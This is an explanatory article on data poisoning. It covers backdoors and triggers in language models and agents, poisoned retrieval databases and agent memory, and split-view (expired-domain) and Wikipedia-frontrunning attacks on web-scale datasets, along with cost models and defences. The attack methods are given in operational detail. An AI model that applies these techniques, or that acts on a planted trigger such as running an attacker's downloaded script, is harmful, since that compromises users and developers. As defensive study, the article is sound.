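# Data poisoning: attacks on training data and why their effects last

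## How training data shapes a model, and what poisoning it means

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters examples before training to make the model misbehave in a way that serves the attacker. This does not require breaking into anyone's computers. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) pointed out that many practitioners build datasets from emails they receive, files users upload and profiles they scrape, with no mechanism to keep malicious contributors out. They also cite a survey of 28 industry organisations, which feared poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning.

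### Training set, loss and weights

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine which output it gives for each input. The input might be an image, a file or a stretch of text, and the output might be a label or the next word. The training set is the collection of examples used to set the weights. For a classifier, each example is an input paired with its correct label. Text used to train a language model needs no separate labels, because the correct answer at each point is the word that comes next in the text.

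The loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the total loss over the training set. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) write this total as a plain sum with one term per example. They note that the minimisation problem is too hard to solve exactly for deep networks, so developers use computationally intensive heuristics to find good weights. Every example influences the resulting weights, and the sum contains no information about who supplied an example or why.

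A toy malware filter illustrates the process. The filter gives each file one suspicion score. Its training set holds 100 benign files with a mean score of 2 and 100 malicious files with a mean score of 8. The filter learns two weights, the mean score of each class. The mean minimises the total squared distance to the scores, so learning it is a form of loss minimisation. The filter sets its threshold midway between the two means, at 5, and blocks any file that scores higher.

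### From web text to a deployed model

Language models are trained in several stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pretraining as feeding a model massive and diverse data to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge. Most of that data is text scraped from the web. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or agent. It includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, based on human preferences or automatic checks on tasks such as maths and code. Many developers now add a stage between the two, called midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as training on more specialised data, such as code, maths and text formatted as instructions, while keeping some of the general data.

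Each training phase starts with the weights from the previous one, so any effects of poisoned pretraining data are still present when post-training begins. Whether post-training removes them has to be tested experimentally. Datasets also get smaller in later phases, and the post-training set is often orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining set. During deployment, the weights normally stay fixed and users supply only inputs.

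Outsiders can add data most easily during pretraining. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes this stage, which anyone who can place content on the web may reach, from later stages, where attacks assume access that an arbitrary web user lacks. The distinction is probably less sharp in practice, because post-training can also use public data. The developer Arcee built the instruction-tuning set for its Trinity Large model from public and custom instruction data, then filtered it for quality, formatting and length, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Someone who publishes an instruction dataset that a developer later uses has a way into post-training, and a well-written poisoned example could pass all three filters. Some systems also take in new training data after release. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial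 Environments* (2014) lists classifiers that retrain on data collected during use among the natural targets of poisoning.

The term "poisoning" is used in broader and narrower senses. In the narrower sense, data poisoning works by changing a model's weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses the term more broadly, to cover attacks on pretraining, instruction tuning and preference data as well as tampering with the documents a model retrieves, its stored memories and the descriptions of its tools. Tampered documents, memories and tool descriptions reach a finished model as input and don't change its weights, so tampering with them belongs with prompt injection and other run-time attacks.

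### An optimisation inside an optimisation

Write *D* for the clean training data, *P* for the attacker's examples and θ for the weights. Training on the combined set produces

$$\hat\theta(P) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,D\cup P} \ell\big(F_\theta(x),\,y\big)$$

where *F* is the model and ℓ the loss on one example. Let *A* be a score for how well a set of weights serves the attacker at test time. The attacker's problem is then

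$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{C},\;|P|\le k} A\big(\hat\theta(P)\big)$$

The limit *k* caps the number of examples, and the set *C* contains whatever the attacker can submit, such as real files, web pages that a scraper would keep, and images with plausible labels.

The attacker chooses *P* but influences the weights only through the developer's training run. To evaluate a candidate *P*, the attacker has to work out what training on it would produce, which means solving the training problem inside the attacker's own. Researchers call this a bilevel problem. Trying candidates one by one would require a full training run for each.

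For the malware filter, the inner problem can be solved by hand. Suppose the developer accepts uploaded files with the uploader's own labels, and an attacker uploads twenty files that score 14, all labelled benign. The benign mean becomes (100 × 2 + 20 × 14) / 120 = 4, and the threshold moves to (4 + 8) / 2 = 6. A malicious file scoring 5.5, which the filter used to block, now passes every time until someone retrains the filter on different data. The poison makes up 20 of 220 files, a poisoning rate of about 9%. Twenty files scoring 26 would have pushed the threshold to 7. Higher scores would push it further, so the attacker is limited only by what can be submitted and what a curator would notice.

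*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) shows how to construct a poison point, a training example designed to raise a model's error. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that depends only on some of its training points, mostly those near the boundary. The boundary shifts smoothly as one training point moves, so Biggio and colleagues could calculate which way to move a poison point to increase the error. They copied an example from one class and flipped its label, then repeatedly moved it and recomputed the model until the error stopped rising. On pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images, a single poison point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20% in the runs they displayed. When the model had to tell 7 from 1, the poison point began as a 7 labelled as a 1, and its lower stroke gradually straightened to resemble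 a 1.

These figures come from a setting that favours the attacker. Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training data, though they called the second assumption generally unrealistic. The training set was also tiny, at 100 images, and results varied a good deal between runs.

The same calculation takes far more computation for neural networks. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) reduced the computation by tracing the attacker's objective backwards through the training procedure to the poison points. Even so, *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, found it still unclear whether attacks aimed at raising a deep network's overall error work in practice. Many attackers skip the optimisation. They write examples that pair a chosen input with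 the output they want and rely on ordinary training to teach the model that pairing. This is somewhat less effective, but it requires access to neither the model nor the clean data.

### What attackers want

Cinà and colleagues sort attacks by goal. In the first kind, which they call indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker wants the model to do badly on clean inputs in general. This kind is the easiest to notice, because developers routinely measure accuracy on a validation set of examples held out from training, and a general loss of accuracy will show up there.

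A targeted attack makes the model wrong on particular inputs and leaves the rest alone. In the malware example, only files scoring between 5 and 6 get a different verdict, so if the developer's validation files cluster around 2 and 8, the measured accuracy may hardly change. Neural networks can also be targeted, though the reported success of these attacks has depended heavily on laboratory conditions. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced two such attacks on image classifiers, with success rates of 92% and 88% in setups close to the original ones. The rates fell to 51% and 19% with a more common training algorithm and routine random flips and crops of the training images.

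In a backdoor attack, the misbehaviour (the payload) appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Gu and colleagues trained a classifier of US street signs to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs when the stop signs had a particular sticker on them, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on ordinary images dropped by less than 1%, so testing on a validation set without stickers would give almost no sign of the backdoor. This stealth requires the attacker to act twice, first to poison the training data and later to get the trigger into an input.

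The toy filter could not hold a backdoor because it has no weight that can store a trigger separately from the score, but a neural network has room for one. Gu and colleagues suggest picturing two networks side by side, one doing the intended task and the other detecting the trigger, with a final layer that lets the second override the first. The attacker cannot add a second network to someone else's design, but training on poisoned data can produce weights that make a single network do both tasks.

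The standards agency NIST used the same division in its 2023 taxonomy, calling general degradation "availability poisoning", and added model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model itself. For language models, it is often more useful to distinguish attacks that need a trigger from those that don't. Trigger-free poisoning can train a model to repeat a false claim, so that every user who asks the relevant question gets the wrong answer without further action by the attacker.

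### Noise, mistakes and poison

Training sets contain errors even when nobody attacks them. In malware detection, for example, users of VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files, often report wrong labels, according to *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*. The filter shows why such errors usually do less harm than poison. Suppose a careless annotator swaps the labels of ten benign and ten malicious files, each with the average score of its class. This creates twenty wrong labels, as many as the attacker used, and moves the two means to 2.6 and 7.4, but the threshold stays at exactly 5 because the errors cancel out.

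Mistakes have more effect when they all push the threshold in the same direction. If twenty extra malicious files with the ordinary score of 8 were added with benign labels, the threshold would rise to 5.5. The attacker's twenty files moved it twice as far, because the attacker chose their scores as well as their labels. Biggio and colleagues saw the same gap in their experiments. They always started from one randomly chosen example with a flipped label, and after optimisation the error was well above what the flip alone had caused. A model's tolerance for random noise therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will withstand poisoning.

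Innocent bad data is hard to distinguish from poison by looking at the model. A thousand scraped copies of an honest mistake change the weights exactly as they would if someone had planted them, because the training loss doesn't depend on intent. But when a developer introduces a new filter, an attacker can study it and rewrite the poison to get through, whereas honest mistakes don't change in response.

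### From spam filters to web-scale data

Research on poisoning began with spam. At a conference in 2004 the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed that added words could get a spam message past a statistical filter, but that was evasion of a trained filter. In the same year Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, went after the training data. They put common English words into spam messages, in both the training and the test set, so that the filter came to treat everyday vocabulary as a sign of spam. The share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 85% to 67%. They thought a real attack would be much harder, since it would need the cooperation of the most active spammers and would work slowly on filters that had already learned from clean mail. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*,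 tried another approach, flooding a self-training filter with one-word spam messages. He needed 341,700 of them to get 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam messages delivered, and concluded that poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable". (Cinà and colleagues date the first indiscriminate poisoning attacks to 2006, which overlooks the 2004 report.)

The 2012 attack on support vector machines made the subject mathematical, and in 2017 BadNets brought backdoors to image recognition. The attacker in BadNets is a company hired to train the victim's model, or the supplier of a ready-made one, and so has full control of training, which gives it far more power than an outside contributor. Later that year, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) reported success rates above 90% from adding a small number of examples to the training set and changing nothing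 else. Attention has since moved to language models and the web text they train on. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reported that 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, all pretrained from scratch.

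## How poisoning differs from attacks on a running model

Graham-Cumming's padded spam message was a run-time attack because it targeted a finished filter through its input and didn't change the filter itself. Run-time attacks give quick results and need no access to training data, so an attacker has reason to choose poisoning only if it offers something run-time attacks don't.

### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injection

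An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often only slightly, to make a model misclassify it. In the notation used earlier for training, the attacker takes an input *x* with correct label *y* and solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(F_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

where δ is the change and ε caps its size. The weights θ are constants here, so the attacker has no training problem to solve along the way. An attacker who has the weights can calculate which way to change the input. One who doesn't can send the model many queries, or build the example on a similar model and hope that it also works on the target, as NIST (2025) explains in a newer edition of its taxonomy.

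With the toy malware filter, an attacker could pad a malicious file that scores 5.5 with harmless code until it scores 4.9. That file gets through, but the threshold stays at 5, so the next file needs its own padding. In the stop sign experiment by Gu and colleagues, the Post-it note worked because poisoned training had taught the classifier to react to it. NIST describes another attack in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs to fool an ordinary classifier. They had to compute a pattern that would mislead that classifier, whereas a poisoner can choose the sticker first and teach the model to respond to it.

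A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce output its developer tried to prevent, and the attacker is the user who enters it. NIST groups the manual methods by the weakness they exploit. Some set the model's goals against each other, for example by asking it to play a role or forbidding it to refuse. Others put the request into a form the model can understand but its safety training didn't cover, such as Morse code or a rare language.

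Prompt injection works because the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents all reach a language model through the same channel, and the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data. From here on, the term refers to the indirect form, in which a third party hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read while working for a user, who is usually the victim.

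| | When the attacker acts | Access needed | Who is affected | Evidence left behind | How a defender fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | At each use | Control of the input, plus the weights, many queries or a similar model | Whoever relies on that output | The altered input, if someone logged it | Train on such examples, at some cost in accuracy |
| Jailbreak | In each conversation | Ordinary use of the model | The developer, and anyone harmed by the output | A conversation tied to an account | Filter inputs and outputs, add safety training, ban the account |
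| Prompt injection | Before the model reads the text | Control of a document, message or page that the model will read | The user of the application | The hidden text, at its source and in logs | Remove the text, limit what the model may do after reading untrusted material |
| Data poisoning | Before training | A way to get examples into the training set | All users, or those whose input contains the trigger | Poisoned examples in the stored training set, and their effect on the weights | Remove the examples and retrain, or try to train the effect away |

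A developer can usually install a new filter against run-time attacks without changing the model, though these fixes are far from complete. NIST found that current models are still highly vulnerable to direct prompting attacks, and it found no defence that fully protects against prompt injection. Run-time attacks are also easier to trace, because the malicious prompt is in the same log as the response. After trigger-free poisoning, the log contains an ordinary question followed by a wrong answer. To find the cause, the developer must have kept the training set and know what to search for.

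### When poisoning is cheaper

Suppose a run-time attack costs *c* for each successful use, while poisoning costs *C* once. For *N* uses the totals are *cN* and *C*, so poisoning is cheaper when

$$N > \frac{C}{c}$$

If, for illustration, each run-time attack cost $2 and poisoning the model cost $1,000, the attacker would break even at 500 uses and pay nothing for any more. A poisoned model with a million users could pass that number in a day, while one that serves a small company might never reach it. The uses also end when the developer replaces the model, unless the poison gets into the next one.

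The comparison depends heavily on *c*, which can be very small. NIST describes optimised strings that jailbreak a model on many requests and often work on other models. An attacker pays once to find such a string and can then reuse it for almost nothing. If *c* is one cent, the break-even point in the example rises to 100,000. Poisoning therefore has the clearest cost advantage when each run-time attack takes fresh work, such as getting a malicious email to each new victim.

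Poisoning can also fail. If it works with probability *p*, it yields *pN* successful uses on average. Getting the same number from run-time attacks would cost *cpN*, so the break-even point becomes *C*/(*pc*). A one-in-ten chance of success raises it from 500 uses to 5,000. NIST describes attackers with limited financial resources controlling a fraction of the public datasets used for training, which gives some reason to think *C* can be low. Most of the uncertainty in the break-even point probably comes from *p*.

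### Feedback, inclusion and timing

A jailbreaker sees the model's answer within seconds and can adjust the prompt. NIST describes a fully automatic version, in which one model writes jailbreaks, the target responds and a third model judges the responses, all through ordinary queries. A poisoner has to write the poisoned examples before the target model exists and may wait months to see any result. According to Cinà and colleagues, most poisoning attacks made without full knowledge of the target rely on a surrogate, a model the attacker trains to stand in for it. The attacker can test freely on the surrogate but can't be sure the target will behave the same way.

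The attacker in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* has to work without knowing the model's architecture, the other training data, or the chat template, which is the fixed markup that separates the user's turns from the model's. When the researchers wrote poison as sample conversations, they used 32 public templates and deliberately left out the one their own model would use.

The poisoner also can't be certain that the examples will end up in the training data. A crawler has to find the page, and the page then has to survive filtering and the removal of duplicates. *Agentic Backdoors* doesn't test this stage. It assumes that the poison enters the pretraining data at random positions, so its success rates apply only to poison that is already in the data.

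The developer decides when to collect data, train the model and release it, so an attacker who wants to influence an election next month can't count on the poisoned model being released in time. The attacker also can't withdraw the poison after training if the plan changes. A well-chosen payload can restore some control. In *Agentic Backdoors*, the poisoned agent runs a command that downloads and executes a script from an address the attacker controls. The address is fixed in the weights, but the attacker can change the script at any time. But the attacker has to keep the address online, and defenders can block it.

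### How far "one-time" holds

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists barely visible patterns in images as triggers, along with particular words, sentences and writing styles in text. NIST adds physical objects such as sunglasses and earrings, which researchers have used against facial recognition. Whether poisoning is a one-time act depends less on the trigger's form than on who puts it into the input.

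A rare-string trigger is a sequence of characters that almost never occurs in normal text. This keeps the backdoor from going off by accident, but someone has to deliver the string. In *Agentic Backdoors*, the attacker plants it somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page. The researchers simulated this by adding a short block of context containing the string, such as a ticket excerpt or the end of a log file, to an otherwise harmless task. The attacker thus needs the same access as for prompt injection and pays for it again. If each delivery costs *d*, the total is *C* + *dN*, and poisoning is cheaper only when

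$$N > \frac{C}{c-d}$$

If each delivery costs $0.50, the break-even point in the example rises from 500 to 667 uses. If delivering the trigger costs as much as an ordinary prompt injection, poisoning never becomes the cheaper attack. It might still be worthwhile for stealth, because a meaningless string contains no hidden instructions for a filter to detect. One planted string can also reach many agents if they all read the same page, which lowers the cost per use.

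Triggering a backdoor takes almost no effort when the attacker is also the user. NIST describes backdoors planted through poisoned human feedback, where adding a certain word to a prompt makes the model comply with any request. The attacker can type the word or share it with others. The backdoor works like a jailbreak, but it is stored in the model's weights, and a developer who doesn't know the word will have trouble finding the backdoor by testing.

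An ordinary-string trigger already occurs in the victim's environment. *Agentic Backdoors* used file paths containing the name of an AI company, which someone working on that company's machines might well include in a normal request. Because the victim supplies the trigger, the attacker has nothing to deliver and *d* is zero. In the largest model tested, this trigger set off the payload far more often than the rare string did. NIST's statement that backdoor attacks require control of both training data and test inputs is therefore true of rare strings but not of triggers the victim supplies.

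The attacker can't choose when the attack activates or prevent it from activating for anyone whose files happen to match. Each unplanned activation gives someone a chance to notice the attack. But defenders can't strip common file paths from an agent's input without making the agent less useful.

Trigger-free poisoning, such as planting a false claim that the model repeats to everyone who asks, requires no further action from the attacker. This makes it the closest to a one-time attack, but also the easiest to notice, since anyone who knows the right answer can see the error.

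### Databases, memories and model files

The broader sense of poisoning covers cases that behave quite differently. OWASP, a software-security organisation, lists *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* as a risk and includes in it the manipulation of embedding data, the text that a system converts into numerical vectors for searching. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) explains that the damage persists because the model learns from poisoned data during training. That can't explain the paper's own practical example, a company support portal that looks up answers in tampered documents. Three questions help to separate these cases.

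| Case | Do the weights change? | Must the attacker return? | Does deleting the source undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned retrieval database | No | Not while the text stays in the database | Yes, for later queries |
| Poisoned agent memory | No | Not while the agent can still retrieve a poisoned entry | No, the agent has its own copies |
| Model that keeps learning from users | Yes, through training | Depends on how long the developer keeps old data | Only after retraining |
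| Tampered weights in a repository | Yes, directly | No | Not for copies already downloaded |

#### Retrieval databases

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a database for the few texts most relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. A malicious text has to rank among those few and then steer the model towards the attacker's answer. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) reported high success rates against eight language models with five malicious texts per target question, in databases of 2.7 million to 8.8 million clean texts. It compared these texts with attacks that met only one of these two conditions. Strings of random characters could be retrieved but didn't produce the attacker's answer, while another kind of optimised text didn't rank high enough to be retrieved.

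Five texts among 2.7 million is about 0.0002%, but this share is a poor measure of the attack's difficulty, because the search picks out the texts that best match the query, however many irrelevant ones surround them. *UniC-RAG* (2025) later used even fewer texts per query. It optimised 100 texts together and attacked 2,000 queries with over 90% success. At five texts per query, the attack would have needed 10,000 texts.

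The repair is also much simpler than for a trained model, because a developer can remove the cause by deleting the malicious texts, without changing the model's weights. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes a filter between retrieval and generation. The filter relies on the tendency of malicious texts to overlap heavily with the target question and the attacker's answer, while clean texts cover broader context. OWASP itself recommends keeping information supplied by users in a searchable database because the developer can correct it there without retraining. Its definition of poisoning leaves out this difference between databases and trained models. NIST classes tampering with a retrieval database as indirect prompt injection, which describes the mechanism better.

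#### Agent memory

Attacks on agent memory are harder to classify, because the agent itself can save the malicious input. Many agents save notes at the end of a session and read the relevant ones at the start of the next. A malicious instruction in one email can therefore become a stored "preference" that the agent follows long after the email is gone. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) points out that a single injection can affect later sessions "without crossing a training gate". Such an attack has some of the durability of poisoning but doesn't require access to a training set.

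Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured how durable this is. They gave agents sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, added one malicious text to one tool result in the first session, and did not interfere again. They tested five memory systems with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. A plain malicious text led the agent to do what the attacker wanted in 8–21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. When the researchers tuned the text to each system, it did so in 9–46%.

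They also found that the poison spreads. An agent that acts on a poisoned note may record what it did, which creates another poisoned note. With the tuned texts, 37–63% of the sessions that retrieved any poison retrieved at least one entry that the agent had written or changed after the original attack. Deleting the email then doesn't help, and deleting the first bad note may not be enough. Wiping the whole memory would work, but it would also delete everything useful in it. Replacing the model probably would not help, since texts tuned on Luna also worked on agents built with three other models.

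Evidence on how quickly the effect fades is mixed. In longer sequences that switched between kinds of task, Yang and colleagues saw it weaken over time in four of the five systems. When they first filled the memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, at most about 5% of later tasks were affected. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) found no general steady decline over rounds of harmless use. The two results may be compatible, because that paper tested each stored instruction with a matching prompt, while many tasks in the mixed sequences had little to do with the stored instruction. In one set of tests in *Hidden in Memory* (2026), an external memory manager retrieved poisoned memories for 90–95% of related queries but only 3–8% of distant ones. The topic of a later request is therefore somewhat like an ordinary-string trigger, because the user supplies it without knowing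 its effect.

Poisoned memory becomes data poisoning only if a developer uses the stored notes to train a model.

#### Models that keep learning

When a model retrains on data collected during use, training and deployment overlap. The best-known example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive statements from users. NIST describes another example, attack detectors in industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on recent sensor readings because normal operation drifts over time. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining so that the detector misses the real attack later. This is data poisoning in the narrow sense, but the attacker gets some of the feedback that a pretraining poisoner lacks, because the attacker can see after each retraining whether the last attempt worked.

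Whether the attacker has to return depends on whether the developer keeps training on old data. In the toy malware filter, twenty poisoned files moved the threshold from 5 to 6. Suppose 200 clean benign files with a score of 2 arrive and the filter retrains on everything. The benign mean falls from 4 to 2.75 and the threshold to about 5.4, so the poison's effect weakens but remains. If the filter trains only on recent files, the poisoned ones eventually drop out, the threshold returns to 5, and the attacker has to upload more to move it again.

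#### Tampered weights

An attacker who uploads tampered weights to a public repository doesn't need access to anyone's training set. Unlike a data poisoner, they can test the finished model before publishing it and choose the release date, but they need people to download it. Taking down the upload protects future users but doesn't affect existing copies, and NIST cites research in which backdoors survived when users fine-tuned such a model. A defender looking for the cause may not find any poisoned examples, because an attacker can edit weights directly. OWASP also warns of model files that run malicious code when loaded, which is ordinary malware and doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

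### Three senses of persistence

People who call poisoning persistent can mean different things, and each needs its own evidence.

*Persistence in deployment* means that a poisoning effect lasts while the model is in use because the weights do not change. If the settings also stay the same, a trigger is as likely to work on the last day of deployment as on the first. The effect ends when the developer withdraws or retrains the model.

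*Persistence through later training* means that the effect is still present after further training on clean data. Write *T* for the later training stages and *D*′ for their clean data. The attacker needs the score

$$A\big(T(\hat\theta(P),\,D')\big)$$

to remain high, and fixed weights in deployment tell us nothing about that. New examples may overwrite what the poison taught, or they may never touch it.

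*Persistence across models* means the effect reaches other models. This can happen when another developer reuses the poisoned data, when someone fine-tunes a copy of the poisoned model, or when text generated by the poisoned model ends up in a new training set. A fine-tuned copy starts with the poisoned weights, whereas generated text can pass on only what the model wrote, so evidence that poisoning spreads by one route doesn't show that it spreads by the others.

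### The claim in four premises

The claim under test is that a single small contribution by an outsider is enough to poison a model, and that the effect lasts. For this to be true of a particular attack, four premises have to hold:

1. The poison gets in. The outsider's examples reach the training set and survive data curation.
2. A small amount suffices. The model learns the behaviour from as much poison as one outsider could realistically supply.
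3. The effect survives later training. It is still there in the model that users receive.
4. Nobody finds the poison and removes it, either before training or after release.

The probability *p* in the cost comparison is the chance that all four premises hold. If each had a 50% chance of holding given the ones before it, *p* would be 1/16, and the break-even point in the example would rise from 500 uses to 8,000. The odds in real attacks won't be this neat, and making one premise more likely can make another less likely. Adding more poison makes the model more likely to learn the behaviour but also makes the poison easier to find. NIST notes this trade-off for methods that clean training data, which work better when poison makes up a large share of the data.

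Researchers usually test some of these premises and assume the rest. *Agentic Backdoors* tested whether a small amount of poison is enough and whether its effect survives later training, but assumed that the poison gets into the training data.

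## How an outsider gets text or images into scraped training data

Most early research on poisoning also assumed the first premise, that the poison gets in. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, and thought the reason might be that nobody had worked out how an attacker could be sure of getting poison into one. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, they described two ways to do it, one for image datasets that consist of web addresses and one for text datasets made from Wikipedia. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, have since estimated how often a comment on somebody else's web page would end up in a language model's training data.

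### What the attacker knows and controls

The attacker here is an ordinary web user with a small budget. They can put up a page, buy a domain, edit a wiki article or post a comment, but they have no access to the training code, the data pipeline or the weights, and no help from insiders. The organisation that publishes the dataset and the developers of the software for downloading it are honest.

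An outside attacker can still find out a lot about how training data is collected and filtered. Publishers of open image datasets release the full list of image addresses, and Wikipedia announces when it takes its snapshots. Some developers of open language models also publish their filtering software, so an attacker can test poisoned text against the same filters before posting it. Developers of closed models reveal much less about their data.

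The developer still controls crawling, filtering and timing. Image datasets also limit what the attacker can change. They may be able to replace an image, but they can't change its caption, which is part of the published list, or add new addresses to that list.

### Split-view poisoning: buying expired domains

A dataset of several hundred million captioned images usually contains no images. Storing them would be expensive, and passing them on can raise privacy and copyright problems. The publisher instead releases a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and anyone who wants the images downloads them from the original websites. The publisher and the downloader may therefore see different images at the same address. Split-view poisoning exploits that difference:

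1. A publisher crawls the web, selects images and releases a list of addresses and captions.
2. The owner of one of the listed domains stops paying the yearly registration fee, and the domain expires.
3. An attacker searches the list for expired domains and buys one, either because it is cheap and hosts many listed images or because its captions suit the attack.
4. The attacker puts new images at the old addresses.
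5. A developer downloads the dataset. The software fetches the attacker's images and pairs them with the original captions.

The attacker doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because every download after step 4 returns the new images. Copies made before the purchase stay clean.

Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten datasets an attacker could have taken over. They looked up every domain in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They counted an expired domain as buyable only if a registrar offered it for sale, and left out domains that a speculator already owned. The prices date from July 2023. The last two columns of the table give minimum values.

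| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.55% | 0.02% | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1.3 billion | 0.37% | 0.02% | 2 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
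| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 33 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000) for $60 a year.

The oldest datasets have lost the most domains, but even a new dataset can include expired ones. When COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022, while the study was under way, expired domains costing less than $1,000 already hosted 0.1% of its images. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, long enough for some of the earliest domains to lapse.

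An expired domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download images from it. To count these downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and logged requests for a year, answering each with an error message. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains, including at least one from each domain, and if at least half of its requests to the domains were for that dataset. By this strict count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. The count leaves out people who download only a subset of a dataset, which is how people mostly use the billion-image datasets.

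An attacker can get around the fixed captions by choosing images whose captions already contain the right word. To make a model classify a particular photograph as an apple, for example, they could find 1,000 listed images that have "apple" in the caption and are hosted on domains that are for sale, then buy the domains and replace each image with that photograph. Carlini and colleagues tried this on their own copy of LAION-400M with ten photographs and ten wrong labels, choosing domains that would have cost at most $1,000 in total. The attack worked for 60% of the photographs, using 1,000 poisoned images for each, or 0.00025% of the dataset. A similar attack made an image safety filter classify harmless pictures as pornographic in about 90% of cases. These rates are rough because they come from one training run and ten targets per test.

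To see whether anyone had already done this, Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed hands and whose images had also changed. They found none in LAION-400M and one in CC-3M, which a speculator had bought and was using to show advertisements. The LAION-400M search was much less complete. About 183 million of the dataset's images had changed in some way by August 2022, mostly for innocent reasons as far as anyone can tell, and the researchers inspected only a few thousand of the domains that hosted them.

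After hearing of the attack, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets published hashes, short fingerprints of the original images that show whether a file has changed. One of these maintainers, the non-profit LAION (2024), reports that it computed hashes for its five-billion-image dataset in March 2023 because of this study, and that the cleaned-up version it released in 2024 relies on them. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to img2dataset, the most popular software for downloading such datasets.

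A hash protects a developer only if the download script checks it. FaceScrub and PubFig had hashes before the study, but nearly all the download scripts didn't check them. In October 2026, the documentation on PyPI's *img2dataset* page still listed the check as off by default and recommended it to users who want to be "extra safe". MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, three large datasets released after the study first appeared, had no hashes when Carlini and colleagues updated their results. A developer who knows about split-view poisoning can therefore prevent it easily, but the attack probably still works against developers who run the software with its default settings.

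### Frontrunning: editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia. Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site, so developers train on the regular snapshots it offers instead. Editors often undo malicious edits within minutes, so an edit made at a random time is unlikely to affect a training set. But an attacker who knows when the snapshot will reach an article can edit it just beforehand, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning. Undoing the edit afterwards repairs the live article, but the malicious version stays in the snapshot and in every training set made from it.

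The timing is quite predictable. English Wikipedia takes a snapshot on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Several programs work in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in order, and the whole job takes nearly a day. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, publishes the starting time, and the pace changes little from one snapshot to the next. If the snapshot starts at time $t_0$, it will reach article *i* at about

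$$\hat t_i = t_0 + \left(t_i^{\text{prev}} - t_0^{\text{prev}}\right)$$

where "prev" marks the times for the previous snapshot. An article that the programs copied five hours after the start last time should come up about five hours after the start this time.

Wikipedia doesn't publish the time at which each article is copied, but an attacker can estimate it from the edit history. The programs must have copied the article after the last edit that appears in the snapshot and before the first edit that doesn't. These two edits may be days apart, but the programs copy articles in order, so edits to neighbouring articles narrow the range. Carlini and colleagues could estimate the previous copying time to within 27 minutes on average, and their prediction for the next snapshot was usually off by no more than another 30 minutes. An attacker could therefore expect to predict the copying time to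 within about an hour.

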